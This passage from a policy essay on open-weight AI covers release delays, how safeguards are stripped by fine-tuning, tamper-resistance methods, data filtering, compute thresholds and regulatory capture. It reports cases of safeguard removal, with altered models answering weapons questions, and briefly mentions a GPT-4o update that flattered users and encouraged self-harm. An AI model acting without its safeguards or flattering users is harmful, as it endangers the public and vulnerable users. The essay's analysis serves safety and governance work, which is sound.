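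| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability on secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Public test questions can end up in training data, which may make some open models look better than they are. Irregular's finding about remembered code also suggests this, although it applies to closed models too. The gap between open and closed models is therefore probably longer than two to four months for unfamiliar work. It is larger still for models that fit on a single server, the best of which scored about 10 points below the leading closed model in Mozilla's study.

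### What a few months are worth

A simple calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. Suppose a closed model reveals a serious flaw in a program that runs on a million computers. The maker needs two months to find and repair it. After that, half of the computers that still lack the update install it every two months. The share still unprotected when an equally capable open model appears is

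(1/2)^((G − F) / H),

where G is the gap between the closed and open models, F the time needed to find and repair the flaw, and H the time in which half of the remaining computers install the update, all in months.

| Gap between closed and open models | Time for installing the update | Computers still unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 707,000 |
| 4 months | 2 months | 500,000 |
| 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 210,000 |

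With a gap of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, about a fifth of the computers are still at risk when the open model arrives. If the gap narrowed to three months, as on Raschka's general index, that share would more than triple. With a gap of two months or less, attackers would have the model before anyone could install an update. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which was useful for testing the model but, by this measure, gave the rest of the world very little time to update. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work and have set no end date for this requirement.

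The real delay can be longer or shorter than the gap in test scores suggests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the time between two releases from the time an attacker needs to switch to a new model, and from the time it takes to carry out an attack or put a defence in place. Criminal groups need time to learn to use a new model well, which gives defenders some extra time. Defenders' head start can also begin before a closed model goes on sale, as it did with Mythos Preview. But attackers may get what they need by evading a closed model's safeguards, or by using a slightly weaker open model that is good enough for their target.

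The head start also goes only to those with access. Mozilla had access in April, but most software makers, hospitals and small firms did not. A capable open model may be their first chance to use such a tool freely, and attackers get it on the same day. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders too, but they think its weak safeguards significantly strengthen attackers.

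In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious actors.

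Preparation can make up for some of the lost time. In the example with a four-month gap, half a million computers are unprotected when the open model arrives. If computers installed updates twice as fast, so that half of the remainder did so every month, the number would fall to 250,000. Governments or developers would have to hold the open model back for another two months to achieve the same result.

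## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Delaying a release gives defenders time, but once the weights are public, the only safeguards certain to come with every copy are those built into the model. How long they last depends largely on whether the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or kept it from learning dangerous information.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes trillions of tokens of text. Developers usually then teach it to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A model that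 refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still contain the explanation, and a little more fine-tuning can make the model give it. If the pretraining text contained nothing about the virus, an attacker has to find the information and teach it to the model.

A service also has protections outside the model, such as filters, account bans and the option of withdrawing a faulty version. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a screening program along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave the program off.

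### Ten minutes to remove a safeguard

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested open models with their safeguards removed. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the article, reports that the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

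The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google said that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not publish models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient protections.

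The tests show that the altered models would answer, but not that their answers about weapons were correct or would have helped someone who could already search the internet. This matters less for the abuse stories, because the text itself is the harm.

University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the safeguards of every one. Llama and Gemma were therefore not unusually weak. Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it has recently become much easier and more popular. People who want an altered model also don't have to make it themselves. Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a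 Model* (2026) describes a Californian start-up that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards within weeks of GLM-5.3's release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

To make safeguards harder to remove, some researchers repeatedly tamper with a model during training, as an attacker might, and then adjust the weights so that the tampering has less effect. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep the usual signals between its layers when it processes harmless text, but to produce quite different ones for harmful text, which scrambles the information needed for a useful answer. Developers can combine this with latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid that behaviour despite the disturbance.

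Developers of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Independent testers get much worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, the best independently confirmed result is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text. Most methods fail within dozens of steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

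When O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, it reduced the model's general ability only slightly, and before any tampering it suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as the best alternative. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. A user could therefore remove the protection by accident. The medical software firm that adapts an open model to emergency records, for example, might unknowingly end up with a less safe model than the one it downloaded.

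### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on filtered versions.

Their filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched each document for technical terms drawn from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second, a small language model screened the rest for removal. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, 8% to 9% of the total.

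The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. They still knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered model after the researchers attacked them by fine-tuning on the sensitive papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues consider them more than ten times as resistant to such attacks as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

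Ten thousand steps still take little money or time. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. At that speed, 500 steps take less than an hour. Getting suitable text may be harder. The researchers used a ready-made collection of fairly harmless material, which had cost more than $200,000 to create along with its tests. A real attacker would need more dangerous material and the expertise to recognise it.

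Filtering failed when the model could look up what it had not learned. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summaries. This failure matters less if the person asking could read the paper themselves. But experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. A model that knows no virology might therefore be worse at finding the right paper. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

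Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful data might be too "naive" to detect malicious use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because they appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of them, whereas a model can be abusive or overly obliging without special knowledge.

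Even for biology, training data has to be filtered thoroughly. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction and was about equally capable overall. The two scored about the same on biology, so gpt-oss's knowledge of the subject evidently did not fall in proportion to the text removed.

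### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model has the same gaps for everyone. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public, and training a second large model for the laboratory would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the technology company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, to get both models from a single training run.

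A method called GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared part of the network does so only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

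The researchers measured how well a model predicted text on each subject and compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.77 means the model performs as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training. In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained small models on two million children's stories and made four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters, removable. They tried to restore the removed topics with a little fine-tuning. For comparison, they also tested filtering and an "unlearning" method meant to erase knowledge after training.

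| Method | Other topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the topic, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. The scores for removed topics look high because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other story.

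The results were similar with real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, in models with 800 million weights, and the loss of general ability was small. One training run with four modules gave 16 possible combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. GRAM also worked better with poorly labelled data. When the researchers removed half of the labels, it reduced the ratio for sensitive subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, though general ability was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This could be a considerable advantage, since most text on the internet is unlabelled.

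However, Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They used about half a million tokens of text per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 million and went through them twice. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with filtering.

Roland and colleagues trained models of up to five billion weights and found that the larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. That is encouraging, but they add that larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than smaller ones did. This matters because an attacker cares about what a model can do, not how it compares with an unrestricted version.

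A developer could use the method to publish a model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a service. The developer would then have to protect the complete weights from theft. Nobody has shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in its products and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is a likely example, because programmers need to recognise security flaws to repair them.

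### OpenAI attacks its own model

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

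The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles. They compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

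On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests that OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The extra training made little difference in hacking. The model stayed below o3, and neither could complete any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level, and OpenAI published the weights.

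Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better, for example with more data, more elaborate tools, or the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the study probably overstated the added risk in one respect, because they did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way. OpenAI's decision depended on the model being too weak to cause much harm, not on its safeguards lasting. That argument will no longer hold as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

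OpenAI also defined the danger level, chose the tests and made the final decision. The Centre for Future Generations objects that the company relied on internal standards without outside oversight, and that measuring each model against existing ones means the limit changes as new models are released. SecureBio took part in the tests but had no power to stop the release, so its involvement only partly answers the objection. OpenAI did publish its methods and results, so critics could examine them. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A law could require these tests, but regulators would first need to know what makes a test sufficient.

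### What researchers don't yet know how to do

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering accurately across many languages, and in images as well as text. Finding out whether a model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents |
| Training methods | Removing knowledge deeply once a model has it. Preventing the model from using harmful information that it looks up |
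| Testing | Agreeing on which kinds of tampering to try. Checking the thousands of altered models already online |
| Gradual release | Letting people run part of a model while the rest stays on the developer's servers, without long delays or the risk that someone reconstructs the missing part |
| Tracking | Marking the weights so that investigators can identify a model even after others have changed it |

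Some promising ideas have already had problems. To go beyond filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on false information about dangerous biology. This often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false documents made them more familiar with the subject. Another idea is to distribute a model in encrypted form, so that people could run it only with the developer's cooperation. Current techniques can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

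Testing is difficult because a safeguard that withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another, and a developer lacks the resources to try them all. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may settle for superficial safeguards that happen to score well. They also think anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the effort required. For filtered models, most of that effort may go into collecting the missing knowledge, and nobody has measured how much of that knowledge an attacker would need.

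## Who a rule on models would cover, and whether it favours the largest firms

If people can undo a model's safeguards after its release, its developer needs to find out beforehand how dangerous it could be. A law that requires this has to define which models or companies it covers before anyone has run the tests. Most laws and proposals have used a compute threshold, which applies the duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Critics object that a threshold misses some dangerous models and burdens harmless ones, and some suspect that regulating models at all benefits the largest companies.

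### How to count a model's training

A simple formula gives a good estimate for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token of text, the computer does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust it.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

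6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well short of the 10²⁶ used in President Biden's order and later American laws.

Many newer models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count. One is Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

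6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

K2 is more than twice as large as Llama 3.1, but training it took less than a tenth of the computation, and it falls below both thresholds.

A model's total size alone isn't enough to tell whether a training-compute threshold like the EU's covers it. Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to Moonshot AI. If it used the same share of them for each token as K2, it would use about 90 billion. Training it on as many tokens as K2 would then take 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 19 trillion tokens would put it just over.

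### How much a threshold can tell a regulator

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of thresholds. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, when regulators may want to require protection against theft. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer could stay under the threshold by training less, but the same methods would then produce a worse model.

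Models that take more computation to train also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. A high enough threshold therefore exempts most small developers automatically. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also mentions this advantage.

Heim and Koessler admit that computation is a very crude measure of risk. More computation usually reduces a model's errors, fewer errors usually mean more abilities, and more abilities usually mean more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They would therefore use the computation threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine most further precautions. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the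 risks they create. Heim and Koessler would not use computation to decide who must respect copyright or avoid bias in hiring.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, rejected even this use. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that known problems such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data appear in much smaller models. Better data and training methods also let small models outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

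Such comparisons show how quickly developers learn to get more out of smaller models, but they don't show that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold, because Aya and BLOOM were both far below it. Hooker also compares numbers of parameters, and a small model can make up for its size by training on more text. Her complaint about the choice of threshold figures is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler agree that nobody knows how risky a model at a given level will be, which is why they want crossing the threshold to trigger only light duties.

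Hooker suggested a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentile of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But it would cover the same share of models each year regardless of how many were dangerous, and a developer might not know before training whether its model would be covered.

### Reasoning models and distillation

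Two months after Hooker's essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider its release the clearest sign that thresholds were going out of date. The model does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power to produce an answer, and that computation doesn't count as training. Within months, OpenAI's much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, and it probably fell below the American threshold.

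*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using more computation for each answer, though a model as weak as GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times as much. A law could also count the computation used to run a model, but whether the model exceeded the threshold would then depend on who was using it and how, which a developer that publishes its weights can't know in advance.

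Training itself has also become harder to measure. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only around 1% more computation. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. If they make up 20%, a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining has a total of 11.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the American threshold even though pretraining alone is under it. Legislators would also have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computation used to generate artificial training data, and American states might decide differently from one another.

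Distillation can keep a capable model below the thresholds. If one developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, and another company uses 2 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on the large model's answers, only the large model crosses either threshold. The small one may still have many of the same abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the main ways to stay below a threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Even if a law required it, counting the large model's computation would be difficult if the distillation was secret, as the White House alleged of Moonshot.

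A threshold still identifies the companies at the frontier reasonably well, because they have kept training larger models. It is much worse at identifying efficient open-weight models that trail the frontier by a few months. Neither threshold covered K2, which was among the best open models of its day. A law meant mainly to prevent the publication of dangerous weights would therefore need some other test.

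### Testing abilities, or looking at the company

The most direct alternative is to regulate models that can do dangerous things. EU law already allows for this. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, training with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier. The Commission can add a smaller model with equivalent abilities or impact. Maldonado notes that a developer can also try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. She wants the US Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on abilities and update it regularly.

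Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a test can be used to decide whom the law covers. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the dangers may first arise. A company also has a reason not to look for dangers in its model if finding them would make it subject to the law. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by using the amount of computation to decide who must test their models, and the models' abilities to decide what happens next.

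Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare the risks to those of banking more than those of medicine, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some dangers arise only when models work together. A developer might combine a skilled agent that knows no dangerous biology with a weaker model that knows a good deal, or run hundreds of small models as a team, each far below any threshold.

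Spending is easier to check than abilities, and the companies at the frontier change less often than their models. But a spending test would miss a company that distilled a capable model for a few million dollars, far below the $1 billion threshold, and then published it, which is the kind of case most disputed in the debate about open weights. Revenue tests, which several American laws and bills use, would also miss a start-up that raised $2 billion and spent most of it on training before it earned anything.

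The tests cover very different numbers of models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and 22 more that might have been. Its list names 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. The Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10²³ operations for the EU's basic duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that at least 201 models exceeded it.

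| Test | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | At least 201 models in July 2025, and perhaps 126 more |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 33 models from 12 developers in mid-2025, and perhaps 22 more models |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | One or two models with estimates in mid-2025 |
| $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Roughly the five to ten American firms that build frontier systems |
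| More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A small group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind |
| Dangerous abilities | Unknown until someone chooses the tests and the pass mark |

The names for the combined test come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which described a draft bill in Congress.

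Any fixed threshold will cover more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one model on Epoch's list per staff member, but the ratio would rise to four or five by the end of 2028 if the forecast for that year is right and the unit doesn't grow.

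The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so and tens of models were about to exceed it. Raising the threshold would free staff to concentrate on the most advanced models, but also exempt more of the efficient models that already nearly match them.

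### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Thousands of people may modify an open-weight model, so a law has to define when one of them takes over the developer's duties. As a rough threshold, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining, so hardly anyone will reach the threshold.

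This rule suits the medical software firm that adapts an open model to emergency records. The firm doesn't have to document a model it didn't train, though it still has the duties that come with selling a triage tool. The rule works badly for people who remove safeguards, because doing so takes very little computation. The Financial Times removed them from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The start-up that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards would almost certainly fall far below the one-third threshold as well.

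A law could cover modifications based on how much they change the risk instead of how much computation they take. That would cover the start-up, but a small firm might not be able to tell whether fine-tuning that looked harmless had weakened a safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would leave out nearly everyone who modifies a model, because few of them spend enough to meet it.

Heim and Koessler want the original developer to fine-tune its own model during testing, to find out what others could make it do, and to repeat the tests from time to time. They would not require every altered copy to be measured or tested. Post-training improvements can raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its original training computation by 5 to 20 would. The developer would then be responsible for what it could have discovered before release, while anyone who deliberately made a model more harmful,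 or used it to commit a crime, would be liable under ordinary law. This division is sensible, but it depends on the authorities being able to find whoever altered or misused the model.

### Were the largest firms trying to keep others out?

In 2023 several prominent opponents of model rules said that companies were using fear of AI for commercial advantage. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies were hyping this fear to obtain licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, especially against open-source competitors. That October, Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already compared AI executives who wanted regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

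If they were right, the leading companies would have pressed for expensive rules that smaller rivals couldn't meet. Altman's request for licences fits this fairly well, although he asked Congress to spare start-ups and open-source projects. OpenAI's actions in Europe and California don't fit. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the high-risk category. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened those three companies and almost none of their smaller competitors. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

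By 2025 some of the accusers and the accused were working together. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund to support candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed California's next law on frontier models.

In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights, and Anthropic did not. Axios noted that plentiful open models could reduce the profits of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why they chose differently. OpenAI may have wanted goodwill from the government or from developers, and signing a letter required little of it.

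The large companies now seem readier to accept disclosure and outside audits under a single federal law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo said that both they and safety advocates supported these measures. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary by amuse on X, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing some of the bill's provisions. The bill would also block some state laws. A company that already publishes safety plans gives up little if the law requires it to, and it gains a good deal if it no longer has to follow different rules in each state.

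So the companies have pursued their own interests, but mostly by seeking light and uniform rules. There is less evidence that they wanted heavy rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge because it has repeatedly backed stricter rules. Its support could reflect sincere concern or a belief that it can bear the cost more easily than its rivals.

Smaller companies and their governments lobby as well. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral had reason to care about the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, which the company released just after the member states approved the AI Act, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, barely above the threshold.

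Rules can favour incumbents even if nobody designed them to, and the danger is probably greatest with licences. Howard warned that a licensing board would decide who could build a model as good as the best existing one, which would make it a tempting target for capture. A duty to publish a safety plan gives officials much less power to refuse a newcomer. The risk from audits falls in between. One concern in the commentary on the FRONTIER Act is that there may be too few licensed auditors, so companies would have to queue for approval. But the bill reserves the most demanding assessments for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the queue would delay the incumbents first.

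### What compliance costs, and who is exempt

A fixed compliance cost favours large firms unless the law exempts small ones. Good estimates of the cost of model rules are scarce, but suppose testing and auditing a model costs $2 million whatever its size. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would add 29% to the computing bill for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, but only about 3% at 10²⁶. For a company that spends $1 billion on training, it would add 0.2%.

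The exemption also shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that has continued since they wrote in May 2024, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would now cost about $3 million instead of $7 million. A threshold meant for wealthy companies therefore gradually covers less wealthy ones too. California's legislators added the $100 million minimum to SB 1047 to prevent this, and current American proposals use revenue for the same purpose.

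Under a revenue threshold, a company with $490 million in revenue may have almost no duties while one with $510 million has the full set. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding duties in stages. Its sponsors say it concerns only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The EU's basic duties cover much smaller companies. In August 2026 its AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

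Rules on applications are not necessarily cheaper for small firms. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. Far more companies sell or use such systems than train frontier models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions. It defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A narrower definition could have fixed this. Still, a rule that covers ten developers can easily cost the economy less than one that covers a million users, even if each developer pays a great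 deal.

### Does restricted access concentrate power?

Howard's deepest objection to model rules is that they could concentrate power inside AI companies, whether or not any company lobbied for them. If safety rules lead a developer to offer the public only a filtered service, people inside the company still have the full model. They can extend their lead by fine-tuning it, studying how it works and using it to build the next one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, these insiders could end up with more power than any government, and everyone who wants a share of that power will try to buy access, steal it or infiltrate the company.

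Supporters of regulation take part of this concern seriously. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains how governments could regulate AI by controlling chips, but warns that some ways of doing so could centralise control over an increasingly important technology.

Others reply that publishing the weights doesn't spread power evenly either, because those with the most computing hardware gain most from open models too. A university with one suitable server can run one copy of K3, while a cloud company with 10,000 such servers can run 10,000 copies. Reasoning models widen the gap, since using more computation on each question gets better answers from the same weights. A leading company can also study what an open developer has published and combine it with its own secret methods, without giving the open developer anything in return.

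This reply shows that openness won't equalise power, but not that it makes things worse. The university with one copy is still better off than with a filtered service, even if the cloud company has gained more. For a researcher who needs independence, having a copy at all matters most. If the danger is a company or government trying to dominate others, relative strength matters more, and publication might leave the gap as wide as before or widen it.

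Howard also assumes that people lack access to the full models because of regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models' weights private for years when no law required it, so removing model rules would not make them publish. A ban on publishing weights would worsen the problem he fears, because it would stop other companies from offering an alternative. A duty to test and report would have that effect only if open models regularly failed the tests.

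If anything, his worry about insiders is a reason to watch the companies more closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets without selling access to it. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not cover this, and a rule on applications would cover it only if legislators had thought to include that use. A rule on the company could require it to report what its most capable models were doing internally.

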